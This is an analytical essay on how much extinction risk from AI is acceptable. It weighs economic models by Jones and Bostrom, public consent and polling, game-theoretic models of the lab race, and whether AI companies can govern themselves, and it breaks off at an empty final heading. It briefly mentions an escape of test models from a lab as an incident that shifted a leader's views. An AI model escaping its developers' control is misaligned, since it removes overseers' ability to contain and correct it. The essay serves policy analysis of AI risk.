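Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over the decade is about 1.05% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10)). That is roughly 100 times HSE's limit for a member of the public and ten times its limit for a worker. It is also about the same as the average person's yearly risk of death from all causes, which HSE puts at about one in a hundred, averaged over a lifetime. An AI risk that just met the public limit would come to 0.1% over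 the decade.

The comparison depends on Hubinger's estimate. If it is 100 times too high, AI just meets the limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a lower estimate from forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. In March 2026, they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about three percentage points. Over 75 years, three points is about 1 in 2,500 a year, still four times the limit. Yann LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% would put AI within the limit.

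Yearly limits also suit activities that last decades, such as running a refinery. But the danger from AI may come in a short transition, after which the world is either much safer or gone. When HSE ruled that some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits, it had in mind benefits like jobs, cheaper goods and electricity. It added that what people tolerate may differ in peace and war. AI might cure most diseases, which arguably makes it exceptional enough to need its own calculation, and economists have tried to provide one.

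### Jones's model of growth against extinction

Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a planner should accept for the sake of faster growth, if the planner wants to maximise everyone's expected well-being. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with a standard formula for how much well-being, u, a person gets from a year of consumption, c:

u(c) = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ)

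Death counts as zero, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. The important number is γ, which controls how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is 2 or 3, well-being can't exceed ū, however rich people become.

Jones sets ū using the value that Americans put on their lives, which economists infer from choices about small risks. A typical figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years to live, or $250,000 per year of life, about six times average annual consumption of $40,000. He chooses ū to match that ratio for each value of γ.

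In the model, AI kills everybody immediately with probability δ, and otherwise raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The planner should accept this gamble if (1 − δ) times welfare with AI, assuming people survive, is greater than welfare without it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it. When γ is 2, Jones's formula gives welfare of 325 without AI and about 342 with it, in units where today's average consumption is 1. Growth of 10% would raise welfare by only about 5%, which justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare only to 350.

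The calculation changes greatly if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes that it cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Highest extinction risk worth taking | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
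| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Longer lives matter so much because each additional good year is worth as much as the last, while the benefit of extra wealth levels off. A tenth car, for example, adds little to a good year. With γ at 2 or 3, a 10% risk is too high in every case where AI only makes people richer, but acceptable in every case where it also doubles their lifespans.

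The top row is the least believable. At γ = 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of economics uses values above 1. Results in this logarithmic case are also very sensitive to the level of risk. In a simpler version of the model, the planner chooses how many years to run AI, with 10% growth and a fixed chance of extinction each year. If that chance is 1%, the planner runs it for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If it is 2%, the planner never switches AI on. Life is worth six times consumption in the model, so a 2% chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, more than the 10% that growth adds.

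Poor people gain more from extra consumption than rich people do, so the model implies that the poor should accept larger risks. By this logic, the billionaires who run AI companies have unusually little to gain from growth, though they would gain as much as anyone from a longer life.

Jones's planner must either use AI now or never use it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until research has made the technology safer, and the option to wait seems to me the most important thing missing from the table. Someone who would accept a 29% risk to double human lifespans might still refuse it if ten years of work could reduce the risk to 5%, or if ordinary medical research could add many of the same years.

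### Bostrom's surgery and the people not yet born

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), a philosopher long known for his warnings about human extinction, does let the planner wait. He compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease considering a risky operation, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical change in medicine everyone now alive will die too.

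Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Launching it with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom has since stressed that he was calculating what increases life expectancy, and that it doesn't follow that a 97% risk is acceptable.

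Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the danger. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year's delay removes one percentage point of AI risk. But in his basic model 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year, so it is better to launch at once. The 2.5% comes from assuming that someone expected to live 40 more years faces the same chance of death every year. In reality, about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With that death rate, his formula gives an optimal wait of nearly five years.

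More elaborate versions of the model discount the future, give extra years a diminishing value and let researchers test the finished system. In many of these versions, the best choice is a pause of months or a few years. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology exists, then slowing down before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn most from the real system. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

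All these sums count only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work counted everyone who might ever live and reached the opposite conclusion. According to the summary in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, which goes on to dispute the argument, a civilisation that spread through space could support more than 10²³ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 100 billion lives on average, so almost any delay that made AI safer would be worthwhile.

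In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is angry that Bostrom published his analysis for existing people first and left future generations for later work. He argues that readers will treat the results as advice however carefully Bostrom disclaims them. Critics in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the LessWrong forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, add that existing people also care whether humanity continues. Bostrom replied there that he doesn't think the view that counts only existing people is the whole truth, but that it deserves some weight alongside others. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on the distant future.

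That last point is true, but giving the future less weight than the present is very different from giving it none. A footnote in Bostrom's paper illustrates the difference by allowing the risk to be read as the share of humanity that dies. His simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance of extinction as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and letting the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second plan monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answers that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting a technology proceed, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Jones's model makes the same simplification, and he acknowledges that treating extinction as a special loss could lower his cut-offs.

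When Jones's planner discounts the future less, the acceptable risk can fall or rise, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but no extra years of life, the acceptable risk shrinks towards zero as future generations count for more. If it also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because those generations would live longer too.

### The people who never agreed

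Calculations of life expectancy leave out consent. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs that patient even if the operation is very likely to succeed. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) gives the example of a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the driver and the family in the back. The family would refuse, but the driver does at least ask them, whereas AI leaders have not asked the public.

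Even if the driver sincerely thinks the jump is worthwhile, he has no right to make that choice for his passengers. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that many philosophers believe people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, although attempts to define that right run into well-known puzzles. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent to superintelligence would amount to banning it, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

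A majority vote would still expose the minority to a risk they had refused, and children and future generations would have no vote. So Häggström's proposal doesn't satisfy a strict right not to be put at risk, but it would replace a decision by a few companies with one the public could plausibly recognise as its own.

Defenders of AI development can answer that a ban also harms people who never agreed to it. If a ten-year pause delays an AI-designed drug, a woman with a fatal illness who voted against the pause might die without it. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch. Many people think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, which would make gambling on AI harder to justify than delaying it. A society can also lift a ban but can't reverse extinction. Neither point helps the woman, though, and a permanent ban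 would need public authority just as much as the gamble would.

### What the public wants

Americans mostly want AI to develop more slowly and under firmer rules. In February 2026, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In a Future of Life Institute survey that autumn, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is provably safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such limits, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but the Pew and Gallup results also suggest that most Americans favor caution.

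In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) compared the views of 400 registered US voters with those of 120 experts who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Voters thought the risks were more likely and more damaging than experts did, and were more eager to slow AI development. Yet the two groups broadly agreed on who should manage the risks. More than half of each chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations or non-governmental organisations, which the survey offered as a single option. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. Voters trusted national governments less than experts did, so distrust of companies does not necessarily mean support for a national regulator. The experts may not be representative of their field, because the team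 emailed 8,000 researchers to recruit the 120.

Pollsters have often asked people how likely they think extinction is, but no major survey seems to have asked what probability they would accept. The answers so far suggest that a question about acceptable risk would be hard to ask well. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie E and Moss, 2023) estimated that the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%, and that 68% of Americans worried about AI's harms only a little or not at all in daily life. People who really expected a 15% chance of extinction would probably worry more, so many respondents may have been expressing vague unease. A useful question about tolerance would have to specify what people would get in return for accepting the risk, and what would happen if they refused.

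For now the evidence is indirect. Häggström guesses, without data, that most ordinary people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% risk of AI apocalypse. Bostrom himself thinks few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die immediately. The prices people put on small risks are further evidence. At the $10 million per life behind Jones's figures, an average American would want about $105,000 a year to accept a 1.05% yearly risk of death, more than two and a half times what that person consumes. The true price is probably higher, since people tend to demand more for each extra bit of risk as the danger grows.

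## Why do people who expect a serious chance of disaster keep building?

AI leaders often defend themselves with reasoning like that of Ruth, the invented engineer who stayed in her job because a less careful rival would otherwise do the work. They compare building AI themselves with somebody else building it, not with nobody building it. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It Is Still Intensifying* gives three reasons why people at the labs carry on: some think the benefits outweigh the risks, some think nobody can make dangerous AI safe without building it first, and some fear that a rival will win. Dario Amodei adds that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practice.

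### The less careful rival

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) contains the same worry about authoritarian powers as his later essay, and companies have a similar worry about each other. According to NDTV, each lab doubts its rivals' judgment and concludes that it should arrive first as the "responsible one". In this counterfactual argument, the lab judges an action by what would happen otherwise.

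For the argument to work, a rival must be ready to build AI about as soon if this company stops. The company must also be safer than whoever would take its place, and its presence must not speed up everyone else so much that it cancels out the benefit of its extra care.

People tend to forget the last condition. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a careless company would build AI with a 12% chance of disaster. A careful newcomer would build it with an 8% chance of disaster, and has a one-in-three chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the newcomer lowers the overall risk to about 10.7%. But if the competition leaves both companies less time for testing and adds two percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to about 12.7%. That is higher than the 12% risk without the newcomer, even though the newcomer was right that it would be more careful.

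Companies are also poor judges of whether they are the safe one. Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* reports that Amodei told CNN Anthropic was a "most responsible player". Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, points out that Elon Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and that Sam Altman has defended OpenAI's approach as a hedge against authoritarian AI. If every company joins the race because it trusts itself more than all the others, at most one of them is right, and several companies are racing instead of one.

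### The race to the top

Amodei helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could make its competitors safer. He calls this the race to the top and describes several ways it could happen. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee AI better when companies share detailed analyses of its risks. His most concrete example is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

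Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, describes the race to the top as building the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious lab sets the norms. Amodei rejects that reading, saying that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, and that it works to some extent even for a company that is behind. But he also says it works better for a company that is ahead, and admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Their versions differ, but both give Anthropic a reason to stay at or near the frontier.

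The race to the top lowers the risk only if rivals can see a safety practice, if recruits or customers care enough about it to go elsewhere, and if a rival loses less by copying it than by ignoring it. The race must also lower the risk by more than Anthropic's lead raises it. The first three conditions are plausible for something like outside evaluators. After Amodei proposed giving them employee-like access to every frontier developer, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Hindustan Times.

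Slowing down is different, because a rival that declines to copy a six-month delay gains six months on the company that took it. Amodei seems to accept this. In his September essay, Anthropic commits to evaluators on its own, but would limit the speed of progress only in coordination with other companies, with government support. The main evidence for the wider claim that rivals follow Anthropic's example is his own account of his recruits, and he has an obvious interest in believing that claim.

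### Benefits too large to forgo

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows how much harm a delay can do. The calculations by Jones and Bostrom described earlier suggest that benefits on this scale can justify a considerable risk when the alternative is never to have AI. But they justify full speed only if patients would lose more from a slower approach than everyone would gain in safety, and Amodei himself doesn't seem to think so. He writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. On that view, the benefits are a reason to build AI eventually and to oppose a permanent ban, but not to hurry.

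This argument is also in some tension with the one about rivals. If somebody else would build AI anyway, a company that dropped out would deprive nobody of the cures. If its departure would delay the cures, its rivals can't be close behind, and leaving would give safety research more time. A leader can consistently cite the benefits against a worldwide halt and the rivals against halting alone, but someone defending a single company's participation can't rely fully on both.

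Critics usually underestimate the claim that researchers can't study the danger from a distance. OpenAI's version is "iterative deployment", which means releasing each model, learning from its problems and fixing them in the next. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight. That is a good reason to have a powerful model to study. It is a reason to build the next one quickly only if researchers are running out of things to learn from current models, and Amodei reports the opposite.

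### A race between two companies

Even a leader who finds all these reasons weak may feel unable to stop. Imagine two companies that each choose whether to race or hold back. The first to build very powerful AI wins a prize worth 100, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Racing also creates a chance of disaster, in which each company would lose 300, even if it had held back. For simplicity, the winner collects the prize before any disaster, and disaster is equally likely whether one company races or both do.

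At a 20% risk, each company's expected loss from disaster is 60 once anyone races. A company that races alone therefore gets 100 − 60 = 40, and one that races while its rival also races gets 50 − 60 = −10. At a 40% risk, the expected loss is 120.

| What one company can expect | 20% risk, rival holds back | 20% risk, rival races | 40% risk, rival holds back | 40% risk, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
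| If it races | 40 | −10 | −20 | −70 |
| If it holds back | 0 | −60 | 0 | −120 |

At a 20% chance of disaster, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and end up with −10, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by holding back together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival races, a company does 50 better by racing than by holding back. This would be true even if the harm from the disaster were 3,000, because the company faces the same risk either way. So joining the race can be in a company's interest even when it expects the race to leave it worse off.

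At 40%, racing alone brings −20, so neither company wants to cheat if it trusts the other to hold back. Racing is still the better reply to a racing rival, which means that the two could settle into either pattern. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each go after a hare if they doubt that the others will stay at their posts. The switch comes where the expected cost of disaster equals the prize:

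probability × 300 = 100, so probability = prize ÷ loss = 1/3

When the risk of disaster is below one in three, a promise to hold back achieves nothing by itself, because either company gains 40 by breaking it. A penalty of more than 40 for racing would make mutual restraint stable, and a penalty of more than 50 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. Above one in three, the companies need no penalty if each is sure enough that the other will hold back. A company should hold back if it is at least 71% sure its rival will too when the risk is 40%, or at least 38% sure when the risk is 60%.

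In the example, at a 20% risk, a company in the race would lose 50 by stopping alone but gain 10 from a rule that stopped both companies. It could therefore sincerely want the rule while continuing to race. This is relevant to an objection from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, he says that labs wanting to slow down can do so without anyone's approval, and that their pleas for government intervention are requests for protection from competition. He may still be right about some companies, since a firm that wanted protection would ask for the same rule.

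### What the research models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of the race. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

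The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. If no team knows anybody's skill, including its own, each chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

s = μ / (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams and μ is the range of possible skill. A wider range makes teams safer, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. More teams or more enmity make them less safe. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ set to 1, so a team with zero skill and no precautions can match the most skilled team at full safety.

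| Chance of disaster when teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes things worse in this model because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners. This result is fragile. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites work in which better information helps, since a team that overestimates its rival may spend too much on speed, and one that learns it is far behind may give up. The model's weakest assumption is that safety never helps a team win. This rules out a race to the top, in which careful practice attracts staff and customers.

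Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows it down. Spreading the same total resources over more companies shifts them towards speed and raises the risk. Each company can expect to gain from achieving AGI if there are few enough of them, but above a critical number they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

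The model would explain how executives can warn about AI while building it. But executives who thought the benefits were worth the risk would do the same, so this behaviour is weak evidence for the model. The model's weakest assumption is that companies choose between speed and safety only once, when in reality they can watch a rival slow down and respond.

Tan, whose model covers states as well as companies, looks at the final decision to deploy. If one side deploys first and takes the whole prize, the two sides can expect:

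Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

V is the prize, I is the cost of deploying, D is the harm to each side from a disaster, and π is the probability that the AI is safe. The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares leading with following. Each side deploys as soon as πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose that π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 300. Each side will deploy for any prize above 12.5, but it can expect to lose overall unless the prize is above 87.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". Making the disaster ten times worse would raise the upper figure to 762.5, but it would not deter either side from deploying, because the lower figure would stay at 12.5.

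Tan also includes the argument about careless rivals in the model. If a company thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, going first is worth an extra 10% of D to it, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With D at 300 the premium is 30, enough for the company to deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The premium grows with D, so the people most afraid of disaster have the strongest reason to hurry if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Two companies can each believe that their own AI is the safer one, in which case both hurry.

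The weakest assumption is that if one side waits, the other deploys anyway at the same level of risk. Tan defends the claim that the other deploys anyway by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default. The claim that the risk stays the same matters just as much. In the earlier example, suppose that one company racing creates a 20% risk but two create a 40% risk, because each leaves the other less time for testing. A company facing a racing rival would then get −70 by racing and −60 by staying out, so even a selfish company would stay out.

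Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race either, unless it led to changes such as liability for unsafe deployment or a rule for sharing the prize. The evidence so far is mixed. Amodei says the escape of OpenAI's test models in July 2026 was one of two things that convinced him progress must slow down, but a leader can want a slower race and still be unable to leave it.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to show how competition raises the risk of catastrophe. In the example, three labs pass through a dangerous period that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With a common limit on research, set to serve the labs' joint interest, it lasts 69 months and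 the chance falls to 4.1%. Requiring every lab to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the chance only to 53.6%.

In Gan's model, if just one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors have a more hopeful model, in which competitors also slow down when one company credibly commits to caution. Both results offer some support for a race to the top, but in Gan's model the industry gets much less safety from one lab's restraint than from a rule that binds everyone. Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its capability research immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. He admits that real releases fall short of this, and that foreign rivals would read them too.

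Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His weakest assumption is how strongly labs respond to the prize. He chose a value that makes the model's labs race at the speed he had already assumed, so the model can't be evidence that real labs race that fast.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company is ahead of it. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At moderate risk, the companies may either race or pace themselves, and at high risk, pacing is the only equilibrium. A company can pause on its own and benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster. The threat of a future race also helps keep both companies pacing themselves.

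Pacing becomes harder if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Openness therefore helps here, but it does harm in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, where teams cannot use what they know to enforce restraint. The weakest assumption is that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate whatever the companies do. They pay for much of the research, and a race could take staff and computing power away from it.

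### Is racing a mistake even for the winner?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a bad choice even for someone who cares only about their own side. They write mainly about states, though much of their reasoning applies to companies. They start with the payoffs as supporters of racing see them, then revise them in three steps. The payoff numbers only rank the outcomes.

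| Outcome for one side | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a race | After doubting the winner's dominance | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision reflects dangers that would remain even if researchers learned to make AI do what its makers intend. Someone could still misuse it, for example, or people could gradually hand over power to it. Racing also undermines safety research. A test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use to a company under too much competitive pressure to hold the model back, and if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. The second revision reflects doubts about how much the winner would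 gain. A small lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and the rival might steal the winner's model.

After these two steps, racing alone and mutual restraint are tied at 3. Only the last step turns the race into a stag hunt, so the conclusion depends on cooperation being both feasible and valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is both, noting that rivals cooperated substantially during the Cold War. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no actor is certain to do so and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. They also denied in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. Their argument is strong against starting a race but has less force for companies already in one, and Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

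Even so, a race already under way need not be a prisoner's dilemma, although Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI race one. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher quoted in the article, compares the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and says that survival depends on coordinating to slow down. If the danger is that great, the companies are probably in a stag hunt, where coordination can hold without penalties. In a study for RAND, an American research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) similarly found that mutual restraint between competing states becomes stable once the risk outweighs the advantage of moving first.

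Under the two-company formula, a leader who puts the risk at 10% has passed the switch if disaster would be more than ten times as bad for them as winning would be good. Most people would surely consider their own death and their family's much worse than that. Benefits that everyone would share raise the level of risk needed to pass the switch, because they make racing alone look better than a world in which nobody builds AI. Still, a leader who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and says that competition leaves no choice may need proof that rivals will hold back more than protection from the temptation to race alone.

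But proof is enough only if everyone in the race is worried. If one of the two companies puts the risk at 1%, it expects to gain 97 by racing alone, and it would race even with evidence that its rival is holding back. The worried company, knowing this, would race too.

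## Does accepting the risk disqualify companies from governing themselves?

A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 25% may have reasons to keep building. Whether that leader should also decide how much risk to allow is a separate matter, and many critics think the answer is plainly no. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Under self-governance, each company sets its own limit on the risk it creates.
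2. The people who run these companies gain more from success than other people do.
3. They have shown that they will go ahead at odds other people would refuse.
4. So they will set the limit too loosely.

"Too loosely" means more loosely than the people exposed to the risk would choose. The argument isn't an accusation of lying, and it could apply to leaders who sincerely want to protect the public.

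Companies set most of their own limits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade nine AI companies, found that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who inside Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. Governments can still step in. The US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its public release in June 2026, citing national security. But officials used export controls, which are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands, rather than a limit on catastrophic risk.

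Leaders also stand to gain more than most people if AI goes well, because they get enormous wealth and a place in history on top of the cures that everybody gets. Suppose that anyone would lose 95 units of well-being in a catastrophe, and that an ordinary person would gain 5 from success. Going ahead is worthwhile for that person if the risk is below 5%. A leader who would lose the same 95 but gain 15 breaks even at a risk of 13.6%, without being any more reckless. The real gap may be smaller than the difference in wealth suggests because, as Jones's model implies, an extra billion does little for a billionaire, though power and fame may not lose their appeal so quickly.

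It is harder to show that leaders accept odds others would refuse. In 2026 Amodei again put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 25%, and he was 90–95% sure that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. Like Ruth, the invented engineer, he may be accepting a risk far above his own tolerance because the alternatives look worse, even though going ahead on those beliefs looks reckless. A leader's choice would reveal their real tolerance only if stopping would end the danger, and nobody has faced that choice. The argument doesn't depend on showing that leaders accept odds others would refuse, though. If leaders have more to gain than the public, they have a reason to set a looser limit, whether or not they have acted on it yet.

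### The least worried go first

When several companies each set their own limit, the one that most underestimates the risk can endanger everyone, even if every leader is honest, unselfish and right on average. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe groups in which any member can take a step alone that affects everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and one landowner, who thought that a few would do little harm, did.

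In their model, each of N people estimates what a project is worth to the world and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, which are as likely to be too low as too high. If the project is in fact harmful, and p is the probability that any one person mistakes it for a good idea, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose building an AI system would cause 1 unit of net harm, and companies' estimates of that harm have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A single company then has a 16% chance of wrongly deciding to build it.

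| Companies that can go ahead alone | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one does, if each needs only a positive estimate | 16% | 29% | 50% | 79% |
| The same, if each waits for an estimate of at least +1 | 2% | 4% | 9% | 19% |

The bottom row uses the safety margin that Bostrom and colleagues calculate for a group of four. They borrow the idea from auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Similarly, a company that is the only one that wants to go ahead should suspect that it has made a mistake.

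Real AI companies don't fit the model perfectly. Their leaders read the same research and hire one another's staff, so they probably make similar errors, and if those errors were identical, nine companies would be no more dangerous in this respect than one. Most of them are also already building AI, so the curse matters most for steps that the majority would still refuse to take. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the curse to AI development more broadly and warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome.

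Fear of rivals can rest on the same kind of error. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. If several companies each guess how far their rivals have got, the one that overestimates their progress most has the strongest reason to hurry.

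A single dissenter can also block a plan that needs everybody's agreement. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these offers depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on the same terms. Under those conditions, the least worried company can both start the dangerous project and block the pause.

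*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people who acted without society's approval have done a great deal of good. One of its examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, who pressed his fellow doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that a rule against acting alone might have done more harm than good in the past. But they suggest that this could be because other forces held dissenters back so strongly that a push in the opposite direction was useful. AI developers, by contrast, have investors paying them billions to go ahead. 
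Doctors could also have stopped washing their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong, whereas an AI catastrophe might be impossible to reverse.

### Are founders unusually willing to take risks?

Somebody who considers the risk intolerable is unlikely to found an AI company, and employees who come to that view sometimes leave, as Coxon did. This selects for leaders who are less worried about the risk, or more willing to take it, than the general population, even if entrepreneurs in general have ordinary attitudes to risk.

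The leaders of AI companies may have unusual attitudes to risk. Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, surveyed people at four sites of an innovation and coworking centre and observed their choices in a prize lottery. Entrepreneurs tolerated the most risk, even in small gambles. They were also the most confident in their abilities and believed most strongly that they controlled what happened to them. Chief executives who had not founded their companies typically fell between the founders and the employees.

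The wider evidence on entrepreneurs' appetite for risk is mixed. In experiments with real money at stake, the differences between entrepreneurs and managers tend to be subtler than in self-reports, and may be mainly that entrepreneurs mind losses less. None of this research tested the heads of AI companies, and a small lottery is a poor model of a gamble with eight billion lives. I would guess that founders' confidence matters more than their taste for gambling. A founder with great faith in their own abilities might put the risk at 5% where a more modest person would put it at 20%, even if both would tolerate the same level of risk.

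### Who can overrule a company?

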